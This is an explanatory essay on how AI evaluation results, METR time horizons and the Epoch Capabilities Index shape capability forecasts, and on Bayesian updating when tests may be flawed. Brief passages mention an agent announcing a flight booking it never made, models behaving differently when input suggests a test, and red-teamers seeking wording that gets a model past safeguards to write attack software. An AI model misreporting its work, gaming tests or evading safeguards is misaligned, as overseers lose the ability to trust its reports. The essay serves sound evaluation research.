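# How evaluation results change expectations of AI capability, and why it matters which evaluations are trusted

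## Evaluations, forecasts and deployed performance

An AI evaluation is any planned procedure for finding out what an AI system can do. It can be a set of exam questions that a computer marks in minutes, or a trial in which people do their jobs for months, some with AI and some without. Most current evaluations test general-purpose systems built on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can then write prose, answer questions and write code. AI companies evaluate these systems before releasing them. Governments and independent researchers also evaluate them, and forecasters use the results to estimate what later systems will be able to do.

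People usually use evaluation scores to estimate deployed performance, meaning how well a system does the work people give it in ordinary use, or to predict the performance of a system that nobody has built yet. Both uses require a series of inferences from the score, and most disputes about evaluations are about one of these inferences.

### From a score to an expectation

A language model by itself only turns input into output. To have it repair a program or book a flight, engineers add a harness (sometimes called a "scaffold"), which is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and prompts during a test and limits its time and spending. A model that acts through tools over many steps is called an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent measures the model and harness together.

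A grader, usually another program, then marks each attempt. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the grader checks whether the airline's database contains a reservation, since the agent may announce a booking it never made. Outputs vary from run to run, so testers repeat each task and have to choose how to count successes. If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts and makes three independent attempts at a task, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts may care about the 98%, but a firm whose agent answers customers should look at the 42%.

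Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Too little effort understates the model's ability, but testers can overstate it if they adjust their prompts to fit the questions that produce the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) using separate sets of questions for tuning and for the reported result. Ordinary test settings can also change scores. Anthropic claimed 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but the research organisation Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not say which ones.

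Next comes the step from the score to a claim about ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition on which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025)

 itself relies: a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". Testers never observe that directly. They observe performance on some tasks, and a failure may reflect a missing ability or a bad prompt. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark result is for this reason an inference and not a measurement, and that it presupposes a theory of what being capable consists in. Their example is MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where one question may draw on factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning at once. If the score rises, it is unclear which of these improved.

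A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability its makers claim it measures. When construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading", according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles. Data contamination is one threat to construct validity. If the training data contained the test questions or close copies, the model may score higher than it would on new questions. A different problem is saturation, which occurs when the leading models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A large gain in ability may then raise a model's score by only a point or two.

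The last step is to infer performance outside the test from ability in it. This depends on external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. A test task usually comes with complete instructions and a clear criterion of success, while an employee's task may depend on last month's conversation with a customer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

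Readers rarely know how well all these links hold. Their trust in a test is the probability they assign to it working as its authors describe. Two readers who trust a test to different degrees can agree that a score was reported accurately and still draw different conclusions from it.

### Kinds of evaluation

The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, which has fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule so that systems can be compared. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of reported bugs in popular Python programs. An agent solves a task only if its fix makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Anthropic reports that scores rose from 40% to over 80% in one year.

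A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the basic reason for doing so: each benchmark has its faults, but many separate measurements should improve the estimate. (They will not help against a fault that all the benchmarks share.) A simple average would be unfair to models that took harder tests, so an index needs a statistical model of difficulty. One candidate is item response theory, which comes from the testing of people. In the version that Jo and Wilson describe, the probability of a correct answer is

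$$P = \sigma(a\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the question and a the weight that ability carries on it. The same idea works for whole benchmarks. Let a be 1, and suppose that results from models which took both tests put benchmark A at difficulty 0 and benchmark B at difficulty 2. A model that scores 73% on A then has an ability of 1, and a model that scores 73% on B has an ability of 3.

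In expert red-teaming, specialists search for weaknesses in a system or ways to misuse it, changing their approach as they learn instead of following a fixed list of questions. A security expert might spend a week looking for wording that gets a model to write attack software despite its safeguards. Finding such wording proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a failed search is harder to interpret because another expert with another week might have succeeded.

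In a field trial, researchers measure what happens when people use AI on real or realistic work. For instance, an employer could give an AI assistant to a random half of its support staff and compare how many complaints each half resolves. The difference is the uplift, which is how much access to the system improves people's performance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the comparison needs a relevant baseline, such as people who have the internet but no AI.

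Monitoring after release measures how a system performs in ordinary use. The operator of the flight-booking agent could track complaints and missing reservations each week. This evidence comes from real customers, which no benchmark can offer, but it arrives only after problems have affected them. It also lacks an answer key, so the operator may not know which customers got the wrong flight but didn't complain.

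### How a time horizon is computed

Many forecasts start from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025).

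METR first hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and timed them on a range of tasks. The shortest, picking out a certain type of file, takes three seconds, and the longest, speeding up a program that simulates trades, takes eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If no one has completed a task, researchers estimate its length.

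An AI agent then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 on short tasks towards 0 on long ones. With t for the human time and p for the model's probability of success, the curve is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fitting program picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that sixteen variants of one problem count as four. When t equals h, the fraction is exactly one half, and h is therefore the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Putting p = 0.8 into the formula and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

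$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A model with h of two hours and β of 1 has an 80% horizon of thirty minutes and a predicted 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

Both horizons are read from the same fitted curve, so better results on short tasks can shorten the 50% horizon. METR (2026) reran the calculation for the model Claude Opus 4.6 with every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes changed to a success, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on these easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The choice of tasks affects the horizon even more. To measure this effect, METR redraws its tasks at random many times, refits the curve each time and reports the range of results, which often extends a factor of two in both directions.

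An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish faster than people do, so the horizon does not show how long an agent can work unattended. The success rate is also an average across tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on which people are timed. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted horizons based on the contractors' times. An employer who judges tasks by how long experienced staff take should therefore expect a much shorter horizon. METR (2026) adds that people would delegate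 some work only at success rates of 98% or more, and that it has too few tasks to measure horizons at 99%.

### Present ability, future ability and the scoring of forecasts

Predicting what AI systems will do by a given date requires an assumption about the rate of progress that isn't needed to judge what existing systems can do. Bengio and colleagues discuss present and future capability in separate sections of one chapter, and they consider a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible for the years to 2030.

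The same measurement error can affect expectations of current and future AI capability differently. If every time horizon METR has published were ten times too long, the estimate of what today's systems can do would fall by a factor of ten. The growth rate would not change, because dividing every horizon by ten preserves the ratios between successive models. The forecast date for reaching any fixed horizon would move later by log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doubling times. This is why Kwa and colleagues place more confidence in the slope of their trend than in the horizon of any particular model. A reader may also accept today's measurement in full but doubt that the trend will last.

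Forecasts of capability are useful only if someone can check them afterwards. A checkable forecast attaches a probability to a definite event, such as "some model will score above 90% on this benchmark by 31 December". It is usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 70% gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25 every time. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating makes it worse.

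A forecaster's average Brier score over many questions improves with both better information and better calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But a forecaster with an excellent record on questions about benchmark scores can still be wrong about how well AI performs at work if the benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

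### Who uses the results

The companies that build the most advanced models, known as laboratories, must decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several laboratories added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than showing that a model can provide such help. Laboratories also have a commercial interest in how their models score.

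Independent evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI must decide which models to test and when a result is reliable enough to publish, and their coverage has gaps. METR needs a week or two for each model, skips some, and warns that its list should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models.

Forecasters must turn this evidence into probabilities and dates, and officials must decide whether to act on it. Bengio and colleagues say officials face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave the public exposed. Some governments have begun to set standards for the tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, and NIST, the US standards institute, asked for comments on the draft practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated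 Benchmark Evaluations*.

There are four competing views on which results should most change these readers' expectations. The first is that trends across standard tests are the best guide, because errors in single scores matter less over many models and years. The second is that results from real work deserve the most weight, because tests leave out much of what makes work hard. The third is that a test result shows the least a system can do, since a better harness or more elicitation may bring out more. The fourth, which Jo and Wilson defend, is that a score supports no claim about ability until the tester has stated what the test measures and justified the assumptions behind it.

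## How far a belief should move when the test may be wrong

Supporters of these four views can hold different beliefs after the same result because they trust the test to different degrees. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large the difference is. The size of the revision also depends on what the reader thinks produced the score if the test did not work.

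### Bayes' rule under full trust

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a new model can do a certain job. Before seeing any results, she thinks the probability that it can is 0.30, which is her prior. A capable model passes a certain test with probability 0.9, and an incapable one with probability 0.1. The new model passes the test.

In words, Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the result under that possibility, and then to rescale the products so that they add up to 1. In symbols, with C for "the model is capable" and I for "the model is incapable",

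$$P(C\mid \text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(\text{pass}\mid C)\,P(C)+P(\text{pass}\mid I)\,P(I)}=\frac{0.9\times 0.3}{0.9\times 0.3+0.1\times 0.7}\approx 0.79$$

If the model had failed, the same calculation with 0.1 and 0.9 exchanged would have given 0.05.

Odds often make the calculation easier. The prior odds are 3 to 7, and a pass is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one, so the new odds are 27 to 7, or a probability of about 0.79. For a given prior, the probability after a pass depends only on this ratio. A much harder test that capable models pass 9% of the time and incapable ones 1% of the time has the same ratio, so a pass on it also gives 0.79.

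### An alternative account of the score

So far the employer has accepted the figures of 0.9 and 0.1 without question. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a rule for someone who doesn't. The reader's trust in the test is τ, and the remaining probability, 1 − τ, goes to some other account of how the result came about. Write σ for the stated probability of a result and ρ for its probability under the other account. The reader then applies Bayes' rule as before, but puts a weighted average in place of each stated probability:

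$$P(C\mid \text{pass})=\frac{[\tau\sigma(\text{pass}\mid C)+(1-\tau)\rho(\text{pass}\mid C)]\,P(C)}{\text{the same expression for } C \text{ plus the one for } I}$$

With τ = 1 this is the ordinary rule.

Suppose the employer's trust in the test is 0.5, and she suspects that the questions leaked, in which case any model would pass with probability 0.9. A capable model passes with probability 0.9 whether or not they leaked, while an incapable one passes with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 9 to 1.8, so a pass raises her belief that the model is capable only to 0.44. A fail still lowers it to 0.08, because a model that had seen the answers would seldom fail.

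Now suppose she trusts the test just as much but worries instead that the testers did a poor job of elicitation, in which case any model would pass with probability 0.1. A pass then puts her belief that the model is capable at 0.68, because a badly run test would rarely produce one. A fail puts it at 0.19, because a capable model could easily fail a badly run test.

| What the employer suspects (trust 0.5, prior 0.30) | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail | Trust after a pass | Trust after a fail |
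|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full trust) | 0.79 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contamination | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Weak elicitation | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Either one, equally | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Knowing that somebody "half trusts" a benchmark is therefore not enough to work out what they will believe after a result, because two people who half trust it can end up at 0.44 and 0.68 after the same pass.

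Under the rule, a reader with several suspicions can merge them into one by averaging their pass probabilities, weighted by how likely each suspicion is. In the last row, the employer suspects contamination and weak elicitation equally. The average pass probability is 0.5, so the employer treats a faulty test as a coin flip.

Noor and Yang also discuss a sender with an interest in the outcome. If the employer thinks there is a 50% chance that the company selling the model would report a pass whatever happened, the employer's belief after a reported pass should be 0.43. After a reported fail it should be 0.05, the same as under full trust, because a company that always reports a pass would never report a fail.

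### Surprise and trust in the test

The rule comes from a theorem about which features of Bayes' rule express complete trust. Noor and Yang find only one, which they call Homogeneity. It says that if a result becomes less likely by the same factor under every hypothesis, belief after seeing that result stays the same. The hard test above, with its 9% and 1%, is an example. They argue that a person with doubts should violate Homogeneity, and give the example of a text message asking for money. If a relative sends it, one worries about the relative. A message from an acquaintance might carry the same information about need, but acquaintances ask so rarely that one suspects a scam.

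The employer should apply the same reasoning to the hard test. If its questions leaked, any model still passes with probability 0.9, whereas even a capable model rarely passes a sound version. A pass now moves her belief only from 0.30 to 0.32, although the ratio of the stated probabilities is still 9.

Noor and Yang prove that anyone who drops Homogeneity but keeps the other features of Bayes' rule must update as if by their formula. One of these other features is that a less informative result leaves belief closer to the prior. Under a mild further condition, τ has only one possible value, and so does ρ if trust is incomplete. In principle, an observer could therefore work out how much a person trusts a set of tests, and what the person suspects, by watching how the person reacts to them. The theorem requires trust and suspicion to stay the same across the set, which is plausible for a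 few similar tests from one developer but much less so for tests from developers with very different reputations. Incomplete trust seems to be normal. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not fully confident in what the experimenter told them about the source of their information.

A surprising result also changes trust itself. The revised trust is

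$$\tau'=\frac{\tau\,P_\sigma(\text{pass})}{\tau\,P_\sigma(\text{pass})+(1-\tau)\,P_\rho(\text{pass})}$$

where the two P's are the overall probabilities of a pass if the test works and if it doesn't. With a prior of 0.30, a working test produces a pass with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. A contaminated one does so with probability 0.9. The pass therefore lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.17/(0.17 + 0.45) = 0.27, while a fail would have raised it to 0.87. The employer's new belief is the average of 0.79, which is right if the test works, and her old 0.30, which is right if it doesn't, weighted by the revised trust. That comes to 0.44 again.

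Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005) describes this effect in news reporting. If a newspaper reports a successful cold fusion experiment, a reader who thinks cold fusion very unlikely will rationally conclude that the newspaper is probably unreliable. In the paper's model, newspapers that want a good reputation therefore slant their reports towards what readers already believe.

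How much an outlet slants its reporting depends on whether readers later learn the truth. Suppose readers think one answer is 70% likely and an ordinary outlet's information is right 80% of the time. If readers never learn the truth, the outlet suppresses about 21% of its unwelcome findings, according to the formula in Gentzkow and Shapiro. If they always learn it, the outlet reports honestly. An organisation that publishes AI tests could face a similar temptation, which would be strongest for claims about deployed performance that no one will check.

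### Two tests with one possible flaw

If the model also passes a second test, with different tasks but the same pass rates, the employer's belief rises to 0.97 under full trust. If she suspects contamination, her new belief depends on whether both tests could have leaked for the same reason. Suppose both draw on one question bank, so either both leaked or neither did. An incapable model then passes both with probability 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41, against 0.81 for a capable model, and her belief rises to 0.46. If the tests instead come from unrelated developers and each independently has a 50% chance of having leaked, an incapable model passes both with probability 0.5² = 0.25, and her belief rises to 0.58.

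The second pass from the shared question bank raised her estimate only from 0.44 to 0.46, and a hundred more would leave it at 0.46. Repeated passes rule out the possibility that the test is sound and an incapable model got lucky. But an incapable model that has seen the answers passes as often as a capable one, so more of the same testing can't distinguish them. Five passes on unrelated tests would raise her estimate to 0.89. Many forecasters start from METR's time horizons, and a fault in METR's tasks would be a flaw shared by all those measurements, however many models METR tests.

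Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, worked out how far results from instruments of doubtful reliability can support a hypothesis. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser that gives positive reports at a fixed rate. One of their odder findings is that a second positive report can lower belief in the hypothesis. For example, if the shared question bank stays as it was but even a capable model passes each test only 30% of the time, the first pass raises the employer's belief from 0.30 to 0.34, and the second lowers it to 0.32, undoing about half the gain. Two passes on tests this hard suggest leaked answers so strongly that her trust in the tests drops from 0.50 to 0.15 and then to 0.04.

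Bovens and Hartmann also found that two positive reports from one instrument can be better evidence than two from independent instruments. This is true for the employer if she suspects weak elicitation. After two passes, her belief should be 0.95 if the tests shared one set-up and 0.91 if the set-ups were separate. A model with a bad set-up rarely passes anything, so the first pass suggests that the set-up was good. If the tests shared a set-up, the first pass is also evidence that the second test was set up well.

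That calculation assumes that a badly run test gives every model a fresh 10% chance of passing each time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, instead treats unreliable sources as systematically biased, and finds that this restores the case for varied evidence. The employer's example shows the same effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a faulty set-up passes every model, as a broken grader might, and a 90% chance that it fails every model. Two passes then give a probability of only 0.78 with a shared set-up, but still 0.91 with separate set-ups. Software faults usually recur when a test is rerun, so the assumption of systematic bias seems to fit most automated evaluations better.

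In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier prove that, in their version of the model, two positive reports with separate possible flaws always support a hypothesis more than two that share a possible flaw, other things equal. But the other kind of variety, checking a second consequence of the hypothesis, is sometimes worth less than rechecking the first, even when the sources are probably reliable. They call the preference for varied evidence an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

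All of these models assume that a faulty test provides no information, which *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) identifies as a limitation of the earlier work. A contaminated benchmark may still partly separate good AI models from bad ones. Suppose that after a leak, capable AI models pass with probability 0.95 and incapable ones with probability 0.7. At trust 0.5, the employer's belief after one pass is then 0.50 instead of 0.44. A reader who knows that a test is partly contaminated shouldn't discard the result.

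### How distrust can look like bias

Conservatism is psychologists' term for a tendency to revise beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, and Noor and Yang describe it as a notably robust experimental finding. Distrust of a test has the same effect. They show that if a faulty test would reveal nothing about the model, belief after any result lies between the prior and what it would be if the test were fully trusted. An onlooker who assumes that everybody trusts the test expects the employer's belief to be 0.79 after a pass, sees that it is 0.44, and concludes that she is stubborn. She may instead doubt the test, and the onlooker can't tell which from that one revision.

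Something like confirmation bias also appears. Suppose a sceptic has a prior of 0.30 and an optimist has a prior of 0.70. Both have trust 0.5 in the test, and both think a faulty test amounts to a coin flip. After a pass, the sceptic's trust falls to 0.40 and the optimist's rises to 0.57. After a fail, the reverse happens. Each discounts a result that contradicts their prior more than one that supports it, even though both apply the same rule and start with the same suspicions about the test.

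Doubting a test biases readers' beliefs if the test is in fact sound. A fully trusting reader's belief stays at the prior on average, because expected gains and losses cancel. The sceptic's average belief after the test is 0.27 and the optimist's is 0.73, so the two drift apart. Other suspicions shift everyone's beliefs in the same direction. A reader with a prior of 0.30 drifts down to an average of 0.20 when the suspicion is contamination, and up to 0.36 when it is weak elicitation. Noor and Yang show in general that the alternative account determines the direction of the drift, and the amount of trust affects only its size.

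*Conservative Updating* (2021) describes confirmation bias as a habit of giving the prior more weight after disconfirming news than after confirming news. The sceptic's behaviour fits that description, with a weight of 0.60 on the prior after a pass and 0.43 after a fail. But the sceptic derives these weights from stated doubts, and would have to change them if the doubts changed. An experimenter could test for this difference by varying how rare a result is while keeping its probability ratio fixed, because a distrustful person would take the rarity into account. Noor and Yang compare several well-known rules for biased updating and find that all of them keep Homogeneity, so a person following one of those rules would ignore the rarity.

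In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper published a classic experiment on confirmation bias in views about the death penalty. Their subjects rated studies that supported their own views as more convincing and better done, and Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a Bayesian would do the same. But seeing mixed evidence left both sides more convinced than before, which distrust can explain only under a special condition.

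Suppose two tests with separate possible flaws give one pass and one fail. For someone who fully trusts both tests, the results cancel out. But suppose the sceptic suspects contamination and the optimist suspects weak elicitation, each with trust 0.5. The sceptic's belief then falls from 0.30 to 0.13, and the optimist's rises from 0.70 to 0.87. If both had suspected contamination, both beliefs would have fallen, the sceptic's to 0.13 and the optimist's to 0.46. Noor and Yang prove that mixed evidence strengthens opposed beliefs like this only when what people suspect depends on what they already believed. People who distrust a test for that reason are protecting their belief instead of judging the test.

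### When discounting is reasonable

Philosophers of science have long worried that anyone can save a hypothesis from a bad result by blaming the equipment, a problem known as the Duhem–Quine thesis. Bovens and Hartmann answer that a probability model determines how much to blame the hypothesis and how much to blame the equipment. When the employer who worries about contamination sees a pass, her belief in the model rises from 0.30 to 0.44 and her trust in the test falls from 0.50 to 0.27. She can reasonably discount an unwelcome result this heavily because leaks do occur and she has accepted in return that a fail would count almost in full.

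Suppose a reader starts with a 0.30 probability that a model has a capability, then blames contamination if the model passes a test and poor elicitation if it fails. A pass raises the reader's probability to 0.44, and a fail lowers it only to 0.19. Each update looks fine by itself, but together they match those of someone who thinks a faulty test is a coin flip and whose trust in the test is 0.36, although the reader claims 0.50. The extra distrust comes from choosing the excuse after seeing the result.

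It is also a mistake to estimate the chance of a leak afresh for each result. Suppose the employer suspects a leak from a shared question bank, and the model passes one test from it and fails another. The correct calculation leaves her belief at 0.30, where it began. If she treats the chance of a leak in the second test as independent of the first test, she ends at 0.13, because she discounts the pass for a possible leak but ignores, when she interprets the fail, that the pass made a leak more likely.

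A subtler problem arises when trust in the test depends on one's view of the model. For example, a theory that language models pick up general skills from text makes it more likely both that the test measures general skill and that the model can do the job. Overall trust might stay at 0.5 but be 0.8 if the model is capable and about 0.37 if it isn't. If the suspected fault is contamination, a pass then puts the probability that the model is capable at 0.39 instead of 0.44. If the suspected fault is weak elicitation, the probability is 0.76 instead of 0.68. This matches Bovens and Hartmann's finding that such a theory tends to help when faulty instruments rarely give positive reports and to hurt when they often do. Readers should at least notice when they are arguing for a benchmark and for a model's ability from the same premises.

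### What to settle before the result arrives

Most of these errors disappear if the reader writes some numbers down before seeing the result. The employer could record her prior, her trust in the test, what she suspects is wrong with it, and how often a model would pass if she were right. From these she can calculate, and also record, that a pass will move her belief to 0.44 and a fail to 0.08. If she expects several results, she should decide in advance which of them could share a flaw. If she later learns something she hadn't thought of, such as that the grader crashed, she has to ask whether she would have looked for the crash if the result had pleased her.

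She could also name a check that would settle her suspicion. For contamination, the obvious check is a set of new questions of the same difficulty that no model can have seen. If she trusts this set fully, a second pass raises her belief from 0.44 to 0.87, and a fail lowers it to 0.08.

Another check is calibration, which means trying the instrument on cases where the answer is already known. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of testing an archaeological dating technique on objects with dates carved into them. The employer could give the original test to an older model that she knows can't do the job. If that model fails, her trust in the test rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the new model's pass should leave her 0.68 confident that it can do the job. If the older model passes, her trust falls to 0.1, and her confidence in the new model should be 0.32. This works only if a leak would have helped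 both models. An older model trained before the questions leaked would fail in any case, so she would learn nothing about the new one from its failure. Bovens and Hartmann add that if an instrument is calibrated against another doubtful one and both agree on something implausible, one should trust them less.

Calibrating a test can make its results much more informative. *Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov, 2026) models a forecasting service whose method has a constant bias that customers don't know. In one numerical case, a forecast from a poorly understood service reduces the customer's expected squared error by about 8%. Under the paper's formula, the same forecast reduces it by 50% once customers know the bias and can subtract it. The paper also finds that the service may refuse to pay for an independent assessment even when the benefit to customers exceeds the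 cost, because the service collects only part of that benefit. A company that sells test results could have the same reason to leave its tests uncalibrated.

Writing the numbers down can also show that a test is not worth waiting for. Suppose the employer suspects contamination and her trust in the test is only 0.05. A pass will then move her from 0.30 to 0.31, and a fail will move her to 0.23. She may be right to distrust the test that much, but then she should look for a different one, and she can't cite this one as support when the model fails.

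## The view that trends in standard tests are the best guide

A long series of test scores can be informative even to a reader who trusts no single score. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 138 days. If the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 were only six hours, the doubling time would be 158 days, which is only 15% longer.

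Forecasters who rely on such trends also point out how regular they have been. METR compared how well a straight line, an exponential, and a hyperbola (which reaches infinity at a finite date) fitted the results of models from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR later found similar exponential growth in fields other than software, though at different levels.

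The results are public and come early. METR publishes its data and code, so anyone who doubts the curve can refit it. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart about two weeks after the model's release, before most employers could have learned much from using it.

Tracking a long-term trend requires a scale that outlasts any one benchmark. As *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon saturate each benchmark, and scores on the harder one that replaces it are not comparable with the old scores. METR avoids this problem by ranking tasks by how long they take people. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses statistics to put scores from different benchmarks on one scale.

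### METR's series

In January 2026, METR remeasured many models on a new version of its task set, which has 228 tasks instead of 170 (METR, 2026). The first five rows below come from that release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports the result in the last row, which came a few weeks later.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
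| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March METR corrected a fitting mistake, and the correction lowered its recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a corrected value of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. A 20% cut equals about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the rate METR has measured since 2023.

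That rate is one of three that METR reports. Horizons have doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161), and every 89 days since 2024, for which METR gives no interval. On the older task set, the doubling times for the two shorter periods were 165 and 109 days. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, 7 if every 131 days, and 17 if every 89 days.

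Either progress sped up around 2024 or a few good models happened to arrive close together. The new task set covers only 11 models that led the field when they came out, and even fewer date from 2024 or later, so METR's data can't show which happened.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They adapt item response theory to whole benchmarks, so that the expected score of model i on benchmark j is

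$$s_{ij}=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-d_j)\big)$$

where θ is ability, d is difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the expected scores closest to the reported ones.

The method depends on models tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose an old model was tested only on benchmark A and scored 50%, and a new model was tested only on benchmark B and also scored 50%. A third model scored 73% on A and 27% on B. With slopes of 1, the third model's ability is 1 above the difficulty of A and 1 below the difficulty of B, so B is harder by 2. Since the old and new models each scored 50%, the new model's ability is also higher by 2, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. Models released years apart can be compared through a chain of such overlaps.

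Only differences between ability and difficulty enter the formula, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The number of points the leading model gains in a year is meaningful, but the ratio of two scores is not, so a score of 160 doesn't mean that a model is twice as able as one at 80. The fit ignores release dates, so the method doesn't force the index to rise steadily. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the leading score at 161 in August 2026 and the rate of increase at 15 points a year.

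Because the index draws on many benchmarks, a fault in METR's tasks can affect it only slightly. But most of those benchmarks, like METR's, consist of self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. If AI improves faster on such tasks than on others, both measures will overstate its general progress, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

### From twelve hours to a working month

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would take log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings. The forecast date for that depends on which of METR's three doubling times the forecaster trusts.

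| Period used | Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 |

The choice of period changes the forecast date by 13 months. Sampling error in the growth rate changes it by about seven, since METR's interval of 107 to 161 days gives dates from March to October 2027. That interval shows how much the rate for a fixed period might change with different tasks, but it can't show whether GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, belongs on the same line as current systems. That depends on whether the forecaster thinks something changed in 2023 or 2024.

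Each further doubling adds the same number of days to the gap between the forecast dates. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, and the three doubling periods give dates for it from November 2027 to January 2030.

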